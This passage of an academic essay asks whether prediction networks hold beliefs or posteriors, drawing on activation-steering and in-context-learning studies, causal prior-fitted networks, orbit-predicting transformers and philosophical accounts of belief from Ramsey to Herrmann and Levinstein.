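*Activation steering* adds a fixed vector to a model's activations to push its behavior in a chosen direction. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) treats steering and prompting as two ways to change a posterior over concepts. In this account, examples in the prompt add evidence for a concept, and steering shifts the concept's prior probability.

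Most of their tests used personas, such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist. They asked the model whether it would say a given statement, after showing it up to 128 earlier questions with answers that fit the persona. To get the steering vector, they averaged the activations for persona-matching answers and subtracted the average for the opposite answers. Their model of the behavior is

$$\log\frac{P(c)}{1-P(c)} = b + am + \gamma N^{1-\alpha},$$

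where $P(c)$ is the probability of the persona after $N$ examples, $m$ is the strength of steering, and $b$ gives the prior log odds. The four parameters $a$, $b$, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ come from fitting the formula to data.

With made-up values of $b = -4$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the persona starts with a probability of about 2 percent and reaches 50 percent after 16 examples. Steering that adds 2 to the log odds reduces the number of examples needed to 4, and steering that subtracts 2 raises it to 36. Near the 50 percent point, a small change in steering or in the number of examples can therefore change behavior sharply.

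For Llama-3.1-8B, the formula's predictions at steering strengths left out of the fit had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities across five personas. Predicted and actual crossing points had a correlation of 0.97. Overall results were comparable for two other models of similar size and a 70-billion-parameter Llama. The correlation fell to 0.87 for personas to which the model already assigned high probability. Because the tested strengths were closely spaced, most of these predictions were only interpolations between fitted values.

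The fit is impressive for four parameters, but it is stronger evidence for the formula than for the Bayesian reading. If each example carried the same independent evidence, Bayes' rule would make the log odds grow in proportion to $N$. In the formula, each additional example adds less than the one before, so with $\alpha = 0.5$, 100 examples add only ten times as much as one. Bigelow and colleagues chose this form because earlier work had found similar curves in language models. A mechanism with no posterior over personas would fit equally well if steering and examples each added their own amount to the log odds of an answer.

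They also assume that the probability of a persona-matching answer equals the posterior probability of the persona. A model that assigns the persona a probability of 0.7 then looks the same as one that assigns a probability of 1 to a persona who gives the matching answer 70 percent of the time. Pairs of answers could distinguish the two models. If the first model's persona always gives the matching answer and the alternative never does, two answers should both match with probability 0.7 for that model and 0.49 for the second.

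It would count against the account if steering's effect on the log odds depended on the number of examples, because a change of prior should add the same amount at any context length. It would also count against the account if a few answers opposing the persona failed to pull the log odds back by a predictable amount. The persona tests did not check this, because every example supported the persona. Bigelow and colleagues already report some failures. Very strong steering drives the answers toward 50 percent even after many examples, which no change of prior would do, and they restrict the formula to weaker steering. In some models, such as phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect.

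The length of the steering vector jumped after the first example in the prompt and then grew slowly in most layers, as one might expect if the vector encoded confidence that increased with the evidence. But when Bigelow and colleagues rescaled the vectors to equal length, those computed with examples in the prompt steered the model less effectively than the one computed without any, and the researchers have no explanation for this.

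### Changing the spread but not the best guess

To show that a network uses its uncertainty about a task, an intervention has to change the spread of the encoded posterior while keeping its mean fixed. In language models, it is easy to change the spread of the predicted distribution instead. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B lists of numbers from a normal distribution, and the model learned to predict numbers with roughly the right mean and standard deviation. Activations for different means lay along a curve. Moving them in a straight line from a mean of 300 toward 700 made the predicted distribution much too wide around 500, while moving them along the curve kept its width closer to the correct value.

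Sarfati and colleagues say these curves encode the posterior, but they identified the curves by the distribution of the next number. After 100 numbers with a standard deviation of 100, the posterior for the mean has a standard deviation of about 10, which raises the standard deviation of the prediction only from 100 to 100.5. Nearly all of the width they controlled therefore comes from the randomness of the numbers themselves (aleatoric uncertainty) rather than from uncertainty about the mean.

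A coin network with a bottleneck would allow a cleaner test. One part would condense the earlier tosses into a vector, and a second part would predict later tosses from that vector and any new tosses, without access to the earlier tosses or their number. Researchers would find the directions that encode the posterior's spread, using contexts with many different shares of heads. Then, after 5 heads in 10 tosses, they would widen the encoded posterior from Beta(6, 6) to Beta(2, 2) by editing the vector only along those directions.

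After the edit, the prediction for the next toss should stay at 0.5. If that toss is a head, a network that uses the edited spread should then predict 0.600. A result of 0.538, the correct value without the edit, would mean that the network gets its uncertainty from elsewhere in the vector. A network that used only its best guess about the bias would stay at 0.5 with or without the edit. Edits of the same size in random directions would serve as a control. A result of 0.538 would be harder to interpret in an ordinary transformer, which could undo the edit by rereading the original tosses.

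For regression, a single prediction is enough to test whether a network uses the posterior variance it encodes. With the posterior N(7/6, 1/6) over the weight and noise of variance 1, the predictive distribution at $x = 3$ has mean 3.5 and variance 2.5. Doubling the encoded posterior variance should raise the predictive variance to 4 and leave the mean unchanged. A network that used only its best guess for the weight would return a predictive variance of 1 in both cases.

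## What a distribution over latent variables adds to predictions

If a network that predicts coin flips makes exactly Bayesian predictions after every possible context, then by de Finetti's theorem those predictions determine the posterior over the coin's bias, so the posterior adds no information.

Reparameterizing the latent doesn't change this. If we describe the coin by its log odds, $\log\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}$, Beta(6, 28) becomes a distribution with mean −1.61 and standard deviation 0.47. The uniform prior over the bias becomes a bell-shaped curve over the log odds, centred on zero, and gives the same prediction as before after every sequence of tosses. The posterior can add something to a complete predictive rule only if the latent has some part that we cannot learn from the observations.

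### When the data reveal only a product

Suppose a camera records the tosses. The coin lands heads with probability $a$, and the camera detects each head with probability $b$ and records every missed head as a tail. Each toss is then recorded as heads with probability $ab$. A fair coin with a camera that misses half the heads therefore gives the same distribution of records as a coin that lands heads with probability 0.25 and a perfect camera. Statisticians call $a$ and $b$ *non-identifiable*, because different pairs of values can give the same probability to all possible data.

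Let the priors for $a$ and $b$ be independent and uniform. If 25 percent of an endless record is heads, then $ab = 0.25$ and $a$ lies somewhere between 0.25 and 1. How probability spreads over that range depends entirely on the prior, which here gives the density

$$\pi(a \mid ab = 0.25) = \frac{1}{a\,\ln 4}.$$

The mean is 0.54, and 90 percent of the probability lies between 0.27 and 0.93. Another million tosses would not narrow this.

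A second statistician is certain that the camera is perfect, and uses the first statistician's prior for the product $ab$ as the prior for $a$. The two make identical predictions after every record, but the second ends up certain that $a$ is 0.25. Their predictions would differ only if someone swapped in a camera known to be perfect. The first would then give the next head a probability of 0.54, and the second would give it 0.25.

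The record gives the first statistician some information about $a$, because it rules out every value below 0.25. *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (Florens and Simoni, 2021) shows how data can inform a non-identified parameter in this way when the prior connects it to an identified one. But as *The Bayesian Way* (2025) explains, once the identified part is known, the data add nothing about the rest. The prior over the rest also has to be a proper distribution. With a flat prior over all positive values of $a$ and $b$, there would be no joint posterior.

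Training a predictor network on simulated records could not distinguish between the two views of $a$, but an inference network would learn a different posterior over $a$ from each prior. Probing a predictor for $a$ is also harder to interpret. If the probe's labels came from the first prior, even the best probe on a perfect predictor would account for at most 45 percent of the variation in $a$, however long the record. The probe would convert the product into the estimate of $a$ that its training labels imply, so part of the decoded posterior would come from the probe.

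### Two causal models with the same data

Suppose $X$ measures how much people exercise and $Y$ measures their mood. In the first model, exercise affects mood. $X$ is standard normal, and $Y$ is $0.8X$ plus independent normal noise with variance 0.36. In the second, mood affects exercise. $Y$ is standard normal, and $X$ is $0.8Y$ plus the same kind of noise. In both models, each variable has mean 0 and variance 1 (0.64 + 0.36 for the affected variable), and their covariance is 0.8. These values determine a joint normal distribution, so the two models have the same one.

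Every observed pair therefore has the same likelihood under both models. If each model has a prior probability of one half, its posterior probability is still one half after a million pairs. But the models make different predictions about what happens if someone sets a person's exercise to 2, whatever that person's mood.

| Question | First model | Second model | Average over the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
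| Expected $Y$ for someone observed to have $X = 2$ | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Expected $Y$ after setting $X$ to 2 | 1.6 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Expected $X$ after setting $Y$ to 2 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

A single experiment can favor one model over the other, even though the million observed pairs could not. If someone sets $X$ to 2 and finds that $Y$ is 1.5, the probability of the first model rises from 0.5 to about 0.84. The two models fit the observed pairs equally well because the distributions are normal. With uniform noise, for example, the models would produce differently shaped scatter plots, and enough pairs would show which model was right.

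The posterior over models thus contains information about interventions that the predictive rule for observed pairs lacks. A network could still express this information as a prediction. Suppose designers simulate datasets from both models equally often, add the result of setting $X$ to some value, and train a network to predict that result. By the same argument as for any other hidden quantity, the best output for $X = 2$ is an equal mixture of the two models' distributions, with a mean of 0.8. That mean is 1.6 times the posterior probability of the first model, so one can calculate the posterior from the prediction. This is compatible with the view that parameters only serve to organize predictions, provided that "predictions" includes the results of experiments nobody has run.

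The network's output would still depend on the designers' choice of prior. If they simulated the first model three times as often as the second, the mean would be 1.2 however many pairs the network observed.

### Predicting an outcome and estimating an average effect

Several teams have built *causal prior-fitted networks*, which learn from simulated datasets to estimate the effects of treatments. Melnychuk, Balazadeh and colleagues (2026) compared three of them with TabPFN in *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference*. The usual target is the *average treatment effect*, the difference between the mean outcome if everyone received the treatment and the mean outcome if nobody did. The networks' outputs differ, but none is a posterior over the average treatment effect.

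| Network | Distribution it outputs for patients with given characteristics |
|---|---|
| TabPFN | One patient's outcome, given the treatment received, or the treatment itself |
| Do-PFN | One patient's outcome if someone sets the treatment |
| CausalPFN | The mean outcome of such patients under each treatment |
| CausalFM | The difference between one patient's outcomes with and without treatment |

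More data can make a drug's average effect much more certain while barely changing the prediction for a single patient. Suppose a trial has equally large treated and untreated groups, and tumour sizes have a standard deviation of 2 in each. If the trial has 10,000 patients in total instead of 100, the standard deviation of the posterior for the average effect falls from 0.4 to 0.04, but the standard deviation of the predictive distribution for one more treated patient falls only from 2.02 to 2.00. A doctor who wants to know how one patient will do needs the predictive distribution, while a regulator deciding whether the drug works needs the posterior.

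CausalPFN's output is closer to what the regulator needs, because it leaves out the variation between individual patients. But it covers each kind of patient separately. If there are 100 equally common kinds, and the effect on each has a posterior standard deviation of 0.5, the average effect has a standard deviation of 0.05 if the errors are independent and 0.5 if they are perfectly correlated. Melnychuk and colleagues point out that both assumptions misrepresent the uncertainty, so they adapt Nagler and Rügamer's sampling method to recover whole functions from TabPFN. This part of the problem arises because single predictions don't determine joint predictions, which a complete and coherent predictive rule would provide.

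Even a complete rule for the observed data gives the average effect only under further assumptions. One is that, among patients with the same recorded characteristics, the choice of treatment is unrelated to how they would fare with or without treatment. If doctors also act on something they don't record, that assumption fails, and no one can tell from the data alone. According to *Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual Worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks* (2026), existing causal networks differ mainly in which causal structures their priors assume. A network whose prior contained only the first exercise model would give 1.6 with high confidence. *Temporal Causal Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Panel Data with Learned Reliability Signals* (2026) argues that existing networks cannot flag when the data leave an effect unidentified.

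Melnychuk and colleagues left Do-PFN out of their tests because it allows for non-identifiable effects and therefore, in their view, overestimates uncertainty. That criticism is fair if the recorded characteristics account for how doctors chose treatments, but if they might not, a wide distribution is correct.

### A prior that the data overcome only slowly

A poor prior can also distort the estimate of an identified effect. Suppose half of patients have severe disease, and doctors treat 80 percent of the severe cases but only 20 percent of the mild ones. Untreated tumours measure 4 in severe cases and 2 in mild ones, and treatment shrinks each by 1. Tumours then average 2.6 among treated patients and 2.4 among untreated patients, so the treatment appears to do harm. Comparing patients of equal severity gives the true effect of −1.

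The true effect here differs from the raw difference by −1.2. Melnychuk and colleagues drew 512 datasets from the prior of each of three networks (TabPFN, CausalPFN and CausalFM) and found that this gap, in standardized units, was usually close to zero. A network trained on such datasets therefore starts with a prior that favors effects close to the raw difference. Enough data could reveal the true effect, unlike the direction of causation in the exercise example, but the prior's influence may fade too slowly for the network's uncertainty estimates to be trustworthy.

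The correction adjusts each sampled value of the average effect using the prediction errors for individual patients, weighted by the inverse of the probability of the treatment each patient received. In a comparison of TabPFN versions with and without the correction on 77 benchmark datasets, a corrected version came closest to the distribution of a standard efficient estimator in 71 percent of runs. The correction had a less consistent effect on CausalPFN, perhaps because its training data already included outcomes under both treatments.

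CausalFM's output raises a different problem, because no trial can observe the same patient both with and without treatment. If each outcome has a standard deviation of 2, the standard deviation of their difference is 2.83 if they are uncorrelated and 0.89 if their correlation is 0.9. Even unlimited experiments could not determine that correlation, so it would depend on the prior. A simulator can supply both outcomes, and *Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual Worlds* proposes training on them together, because any noise they share cancels in the difference. But the network's prediction of an individual's difference would still depend on how the designers wrote the simulator.

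### A network that predicts orbits but not forces

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network trained only to predict observations could also answer a question about something other than those observations. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems had an $R^2$ above 0.9999.

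They then trained it further on a small amount of data about gravitational force, which depends on the two masses and the distance between them:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}.$$

Given the true force at 1 percent of the points on each orbit in our solar system, the network predicted the force at the other points poorly. In a larger test with 10,000 systems, a search for a formula that fitted the network's predicted forces gave a different formula for each of five samples of systems. None was sensible, and one made the force proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$. A simple method that received the true positions, velocities and masses recovered the correct law every time.

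Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network relies on piecemeal heuristics instead of one law. They also found that networks trained on move sequences from the board game Othello tended to treat different board positions alike if the same moves were legal in both. Those networks had still learned something useful about the board, since training on moves first raised a transformer's accuracy at judging which player had more pieces from 75 to 96 percent.

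The larger force test has an identifiability weakness. The force on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, but that mass is hard to infer from the orbit because it has almost no effect on the planet's path around a much heavier sun. Simulated planets varied in mass by a factor of up to 10,000. The comparison method received each mass directly, while the network had to infer it from two labelled points per test orbit. The missing masses can't explain the whole failure, though. In the test on our solar system, Vafa and colleagues rescaled the forces within each orbit, which removes the effect of the planet's mass. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the paths, and again recovered the wrong law.

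A model's failure to apply a law is also weak evidence that it hasn't learned the law. Vafa and colleagues gave three language models from 2025 an orbit with 10 of its 450 force values, without saying that the values were forces. Most of the results were poor, although the models' training text surely included Newton's law. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) likewise argues that a video model's wrong output doesn't necessarily mean it lacks the physical law.

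### Ellipses instead of forces

The main objection is that the network may have found a different latent structure. Johannes Kepler described orbits as ellipses decades before Isaac Newton explained them with forces, and anyone who knows a planet's ellipse can predict its path without calculating a force. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trained their own transformers on simulated orbits and probed them for both ellipses and forces. With a context of 100 positions, linear probes recovered the ellipse's dimensions and orientation with an $R^2$ of about 0.998, against about 0.9 for forces. With a context of two positions, the $R^2$ was about 0.999 for forces and about 0.9 for the ellipse. The networks with longer contexts also predicted better.

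The ellipse stays fixed throughout a sequence and governs every observation in it, while the force changes as the planet moves, so the ellipse better fits the definition of a latent task parameter. If Vafa and colleagues' network did encode ellipses, it predicted well because it had inferred the task, and they tested it for the wrong latent variable.

Liu and colleagues probed for ellipses only in simpler networks, which received coordinates as continuous numbers and saw orbits around a sun of fixed mass, so they did not show that the original network encoded ellipses. For the original network, they examined only how it represents its inputs. It divides each coordinate into 7,000 bins and has to learn which bins are neighbours. A linear probe recovered the coordinates from these representations with an $R^2$ of only 0.86, and they suggest that this inaccurate representation of position prevented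 the network from learning forces. But the same network predicts positions almost perfectly, so it must process them accurately somewhere. Vafa and colleagues' results therefore show that excellent prediction doesn't guarantee correct use of Newton's law on a new task, but they don't show that the network predicted without any latent structure.

Liu and colleagues' probes mainly show the format of the information. With the sun's mass fixed, two successive positions and the time between them determine the whole ellipse, so even the short-context network receives enough information to calculate it. For an undisturbed orbit, the two descriptions are interchangeable, like a coin's bias and its log odds.

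The two networks' predictions diverge when something disturbs the planet. Suppose it moves in a circle at distance 1 from the sun, and a push in its direction of travel raises its speed by 10 percent. It will then swing out to a distance of 1.53. A network that calculates forces from the last two positions could predict this as soon as it had seen two positions after the push. A network that fits one ellipse to its whole context would at first predict positions much too close to the old circle.

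## Which of the two counts as belief about the world

Whether a network that predicts orbits also has beliefs about gravity depends partly on what a belief is. Some philosophers identify beliefs by what a system does, and others by a state inside it. They developed most of their accounts with people in mind.

### Belief as readiness to act

Frank Ramsey proposed in "Truth and Probability" (1926) that the strength of a belief is how far its holder is prepared to act on it. Suppose a ticket pays 1 if the next toss lands heads. Someone who will pay at most 0.18 for it believes in heads to degree 0.18, so we can measure the belief from behavior alone. The method assumes that people act on their beliefs to get what they want, which Ramsey considered only approximately true.

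In his 1929 postscript *Probability and Partial Belief*, Ramsey dropped the psychological reading of these numbers and treated them as a consistency condition on the theory that we act to maximise expected utility, the average value we place on the possible outcomes. On this reading, 0.18 describes how a person's choices fit together and needn't measure anything they feel.

A predictor network outputs 0.176 as the probability of heads, but it doesn't want or buy anything. To apply Ramsey's test, we could attach a program that buys tickets on heads priced below the network's probability and sells those priced above it. The belief then belongs to the network and the program together. If we replaced the program with one that treated every output as the probability of tails, the same network would be part of a system that believes in heads to degree 0.824.

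Bruno de Finetti (1933) also tied probability to action. *On the Probability Concept* begins by observing that everyone makes conjectures and uses their probabilities to reason and to control their actions. In his view, a probability expresses someone's uncertainty about an observable event, such as a coin toss, and isn't a property of the coin. *Some Philosophical Reflections on de Finetti's Thought* quotes the requirement behind this view, that a notion has no meaning until we know how to check, in practice, some statement that uses it. The requirement is modeled on Einstein's treatment of time, which replaced a notion everyone had taken for granted with a procedure using light signals.

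Anyone can verify a statement about toss 33, but no finite run of tosses can verify a statement about the coin's bias, $\theta$. Statisticians may still use $\theta$ because, by de Finetti's theorem, exchangeable opinions about tosses have the same mathematical form as opinions about an unknown bias. The parameter is therefore a way of organizing predictions. De Finetti took a similar view of scientific laws, which remain useful for forecasting whether or not we call them true.

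Ye and colleagues adopt this view for sequence models and call the latent parameter "fictitious". In their example, a model questions a patient about their mental health. A conventional Bayesian would start with a prior over the patient's mental state, which nobody can observe and which is hard to define. Ye and colleagues prefer to model the answers the patient hasn't given yet, because a researcher can check those predictions by hiding some of the answers.

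The word suits the patient better than the training data of a Bayes-filtered transformer, where a program draws $\theta$ and stores it, so anyone can look up the value and settle a bet on it. Such a record is missing only when the network is given flips from a real coin.

### Interpretation and inner states

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes a method of prediction he calls the intentional strategy. We treat a system as rational, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. For Dennett, any system is a believer if this strategy reliably predicts much of its behavior, and its beliefs are those that the most predictive interpretation assigns to it.

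Supposing that a lectern wants to stay where it is adds no predictive power, because we already knew it would stay put, so the lectern doesn't count as a believer on this account. Dennett also denies that belief depends on the observer. He imagines Martians who can calculate the motion of every particle in a stockbroker's body. They would miss a real pattern if they didn't see that many different finger movements and sounds would all have placed the same order for shares.

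On this account, even a thermostat has a few minimal beliefs, though it is hard to say what they are about. The same mechanism could control the water level in a tank, and the state that was "about" temperature would then be about the water level. Each sensor or ability added to the device reduces the number of other settings in which it would work.

The coin network is much like the thermostat. Nothing in the network singles out coins, and it would do equally well at predicting balls drawn with replacement from an urn, or whether patients recover. The same is true of an inference network, whose curve over $\theta$ could describe a coin's bias or a drug's success rate.

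Others think belief requires more than a predictable pattern of behavior. Dennett describes one such view, the *language of thought* hypothesis, whose best-known defender was Jerry Fodor. It holds that each belief corresponds to a brain state built from parts, roughly as a sentence is built from words, and that physical processes in the brain mirror the inferences we attribute to the person. On this view, to believe that a coin favors tails is to have a brain state that means this and helps cause what one infers and does.

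Dennett thinks some version of the hypothesis will probably prove correct for people, because a brain has a finite number of cells but copes with an almost unlimited range of situations, and human language is the only known model of a system that could do this. But he insists that the claim that there is a pattern in behavior is empirically separate from the claim that there is a matching pattern in the brain, and that someone can doubt the second without doubting the first.

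Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, quote Dennett's later summary of what he saw as an emerging consensus among interpretivists that, strictly speaking, there are no beliefs. This is hard to reconcile with his claim in *True Believers* that belief is "a perfectly objective phenomenon". If people strictly have no beliefs, it is also unremarkable that a network has none.

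Researchers who study prior-fitted networks tend to use "belief" as Dennett does. In *Bayes-filtered transformers*, Wei calls such a transformer Bayesian by construction even though it never explicitly represents a posterior. She then asks what it "actually believes", meaning its implicit prior and posterior. Fodor would want evidence of an inner state before accepting this usage.

Philosophers of perception have a similar dispute. When people judge an object's size by sight and touch together, they give more weight to the more reliable sense, roughly in line with Bayes' rule. Michael Rescorla argues that successful Bayesian models of perception are approximately true descriptions of the perceptual system, and that the system really does assign probabilities to hypotheses. Ned Block argues that the best Bayesian approach doesn't require probabilistic representations in perception. He points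 out that brain areas tuned to vertical motion also respond to horizontal motion, yet clearly seen vertical motion doesn't look at all horizontal.

Behavior that matches Bayes' rule can't distinguish between them, for the same reason that it can't show whether a coin predictor stores a curve over $\theta$. Evidence that a change carries over from one task to another is more useful. People interpret shading as if light came from above, and researchers have shifted this assumption by giving them misleading feedback through touch. The shift also appeared in a different visual task. A single stored prior used in both tasks would explain this well, but it doesn't have to be a distribution, because a single assumed direction of light would carry over too.

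### Conditions for belief in language models

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, accept that many accounts of belief don't require inner representations. They look for them anyway, because the usual behavioral methods work badly on language models. Economists can pay people for accurate forecasts, but a model can't receive the money and may not have preferences at all. On the other hand, researchers can read and edit all of a model's activations, which nobody can do with a person's brain. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

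- *Accuracy*: the beliefs decoded from it are mostly true on questions where the model should know the answer. True beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs well.
- *Coherence*: the decoded beliefs roughly obey logic or the laws of probability, stay the same when someone rewords a sentence, and extend to combinations such as "A and B".
- *Uniformity*: the same method of decoding works across different subjects.
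- *Use*: the model relies on the representation to produce its output, in the way one would expect of a belief.

Herrmann and Levinstein also explain why looking for only one of these isn't enough. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained probes for accuracy only. The probes were right more than 80 percent of the time on a set of common facts, but their accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 percent when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The probes had found some property that went along with truth in the original sentences.

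Researchers can test coherence without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a model's probabilities for "even" and "odd" should add up to one. However, too many other properties pass this test, including, roughly, "most Westerners believe this". Herrmann and Levinstein admit that they require uniformity largely because it makes a representation useful to researchers. They also cite some evidence against it, which is that the direction that encodes truth seems to differ between plain and negated sentences about cities.

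The conditions concern the truth of sentences, but we can adapt them to a posterior over a coin's bias. To test accuracy, we would decode the posterior and score it against the true biases of simulated coins. Coherence would require the probability that the bias exceeds 1/2 to equal the probability that the log odds exceed zero. Uniformity would require the same probe to work after 10 tosses and after 100. The use condition would require the predictions to change according to Bayes' rule when researchers edit the encoded posterior.

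Even an accurate one-step prediction doesn't give the probability of combinations such as heads on both of the next two tosses, so the conditions count against a system that has only a single number. They don't favor the posterior over predictions in general, because a joint prediction does give those probabilities.

Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether beliefs must also change over time as Bayes' rule requires. Philosophers dispute such requirements more than they dispute the requirement that beliefs be consistent at a single moment. But a requirement on how beliefs change is hard to do without for a latent task, because a distribution over the coin's bias that stayed the same after 100 more tosses would not be a posterior, even though it could be coherent at each moment.

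### The argument that only a posterior will do

One line of thought denies that predictors have any beliefs about the world:

1. Beliefs about the world concern what produces our observations.
2. A prediction concerns only observations.
3. So a network that only makes predictions has no beliefs about the world.

The claim about what beliefs concern is too narrow. We can observe rain, and the belief that it will rain tomorrow is still about the world. A belief about toss 33 is also about the world, as is a belief about the coin's shape.

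A defender could reply that the network predicts its next input, not the toss itself. The two can differ, as they did when the camera missed some heads. But the same objection applies to the inference network. In training, it learned to predict $\theta$, a number in a simulator's output, just as a predictor learns to predict its next input. If anything makes either network's output about a coin, it is the kind of connection to the world that Dennett adds to his thermostat, and neither network has many such connections.

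A single prediction concerns only observations, but a whole predictive rule for exchangeable tosses implies a posterior over the bias, which is just the long-run share of heads. One might object that a system doesn't believe everything its other beliefs imply, just as someone can accept the axioms of geometry without believing every theorem. Dennett's strategy handles this by first assuming that a system believes all the implications of its beliefs, then revising downward where its behavior falls short. Real networks need some revision because their predictions often drift, though an exactly coherent predictor would need none for bets on long runs.

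The premise holds in full when no amount of data could identify the latent, as with the two causal models of exercise and mood.

Even if both premises were true, the argument would need another premise, that a network holds only what it outputs. Herrmann and Levinstein find a similar gap in the argument that language models don't know anything because they only predict sequences. A system's training objective doesn't determine how it meets that objective. Evolution selected our ancestors for reproductive success, and as a by-product we track the truth about some things. Ray and colleagues trained a transformer on a mixture of two processes. It output only next-symbol predictions, but its activations also encoded which process was probably active.

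### The argument that predictions are enough

The opposite argument starts from Ramsey and de Finetti:

1. A belief is whatever guides someone's bets and changes with the evidence.
2. A coherent predictive rule fixes every bet on observable events and how it changes with the evidence.
3. So a predictor with such a rule lacks nothing that belief requires.

The rule $(h+1)/(n+2)$ determines fair prices for bets on more than the next toss. For example, after 5 heads in 32 tosses, it determines a fair price for a ticket that pays 1 if more than a quarter of the next $N$ tosses land heads, for every $N$.

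| What the ticket is about | Fair price |
|---|---|
| The next 10 tosses | 0.266 |
| The next 100 tosses | 0.148 |
| The next 1,000 tosses | 0.134 |
| The coin's bias | 0.132 |

No finite number of tosses could settle the last bet, but a bet on enough tosses approximates it as closely as one likes. For de Finetti, the last row is only a convenient limit of the rows above it.

The claim about evidence is weaker. Suppose an inspector examines the coin and reliably reports that its bias is below 1/4. Someone with the posterior Beta(6, 28) can discard the part of the curve above 1/4 and rescale the rest, which lowers the probability of heads on the next toss from 0.176 to 0.159. A network that accepts only heads and tails as input can't respond to the report.

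An analyst could still get 0.159 out of the network with predictive Monte Carlo, by discarding the long runs in which more than a quarter of the tosses were heads and finding how often toss 33 was a head in the rest. So the rule determines the right response, but the network can't produce it by itself. Neither can an inference network trained only on tosses, although its user can easily cut off the curve.

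De Finetti could answer that the inspector's report is an observable event, so a complete rule would include a prediction for what follows the report. This reply saves the premise for an ideal predictor whose inputs include everything that might bear on the coin, but no trained network has such inputs. People's beliefs do respond to many kinds of evidence, and Dennett's thermostat acquires richer beliefs partly because it can get information about the temperature in more than one way.

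Saying that belief "guides" bets is also ambiguous. It could mean only that degrees of belief fit the bets, as in Ramsey's postscript, or that something in the system causes the bets. Block argued in 1981 that the causes matter. He imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in an enormous table its programmers had filled in beforehand. Its replies would be as sensible as a person's, but Block argued that it would have no intelligence of its own. Anyone who agrees, and thinks belief is similar, must add a condition about how a system produces its predictions.

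### Four systems

Comparing four systems shows how much depends on the choice of account. Each has received 5 heads in 32 tosses of a coin, with a uniform prior over the coin's bias, and each has the same betting program.

- A lookup table lists the correct probability of heads after every sequence of up to 99 tosses.
- A predictor network makes exactly coherent predictions, but no probe has recovered a posterior from its activations.
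- A recurrent predictor has an encoded posterior, and editing that posterior changes its predictions as Bayes' rule prescribes.
- A network with two outputs draws the correct Beta(6, 28) curve on one of them. The other gives every toss a 0.5 probability of heads, and its bets follow the 0.5.

Does each system have a belief about how often the coin lands heads?

| System | Ramsey | De Finetti | Dennett | Fodor | Herrmann and Levinstein |
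|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | Yes | Yes, as opinions about tosses | Yes, a minimal one | No | No |
| Predictor without a decodable posterior | Yes | Yes, as opinions about tosses | Yes, a minimal one | Not on the evidence so far | Not in a useful sense |
| Recurrent predictor with an encoded posterior | Yes | Yes, as opinions about tosses | Yes, a minimal one | Probably | Yes, to a high degree |
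| Network that ignores its posterior | Yes, but that heads and tails are equally likely | The same as for Ramsey | No clear answer | No | No |

The table entries for Fodor apply the language-of-thought view to cases it wasn't designed for, and Ramsey's column depends on the betting program.

The lookup table would need about $10^{30}$ entries. Combinatorial explosion of this kind leads Dennett to expect some economical system of representation in human brains. But a table that covered only 20 tosses would have about a million entries and would fit easily on a phone. We can predict every entry by interpreting the table as a Bayesian with a uniform prior, so it passes Dennett's test.

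If someone changes the table's entry for one sequence from 0.176 to 0.3, no other entry changes, and the table becomes incoherent. Editing the recurrent predictor's encoded posterior, however, changes all of its later predictions together. A state that means something about the coin should affect many predictions in this way, because they depend on the same fact.

The predictor without a decodable posterior is harder to classify. It may recompute what it needs from the raw tosses each time, or it may hold a posterior in a format that nobody has thought to look for. We therefore need more evidence to reach a verdict on Fodor's view, but not on Ramsey's. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that a model might track the truth piecemeal, and that it would then have beliefs in a sense, but without a single representation that researchers could study. On Dennett's view, the network has an advantage over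 the table if it also predicts correctly after 150 tosses, where the table has no entry, because the same interpretation then predicts more of the network's behavior. It may not predict correctly there, since trained networks often get worse on contexts longer than those in training.

The recurrent predictor has some belief on every account, except perhaps a strict version of the language-of-thought view. That version requires states with parts that combine like words, and a list of activations may not have such parts. A looser version requires only a stored state with the right meaning and effects, so the predictor would qualify. Jacqueline Harding, whose criteria Herrmann and Levinstein compare with their own, adds that a representation must be capable of being wrong. The predictor meets this requirement too. If researchers widen its posterior from Beta(6, 6) to Beta(2, 2), it misrepresents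 the evidence and reacts too strongly to the next toss.

The network that ignores its posterior has what the argument for posteriors requires, yet it is the least plausible believer in what that posterior describes. On Ramsey's account, its degree of belief is the one it bets at, 0.5. It also fails the condition of use, and its posterior curve lacks the causal role that Fodor requires. Dennett's strategy gives no clear answer, because drawing the curve is behavior too, and we predict it best by treating the network as well informed about the coin, but predict the bets best by treating it as ignorant. Dennett thinks there may be no fact of the matter about what people believe in comparable cases, such as self-deception.

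The curve is still useful to readers, just as a thermometer is useful without having beliefs about the temperature. An accurate explicit posterior is therefore good evidence about the coin but poor evidence about what the network believes.

The disagreement over the lookup table would remain if the table listed posteriors instead of predictions. Such a table could give the correct Beta distribution after every sequence, and Fodor would object to it just as much. The accounts differ mainly over whether a system's internal workings matter, and that question arises for both predictions and posteriors.

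### The next toss, the frequency and the mechanism

A middle position is that the question has no single answer because it doesn't specify what the network is supposed to believe.

The first is that toss 33 will land heads. A one-step prediction of 0.176 fully specifies a degree of belief in this, and the posterior adds nothing further.

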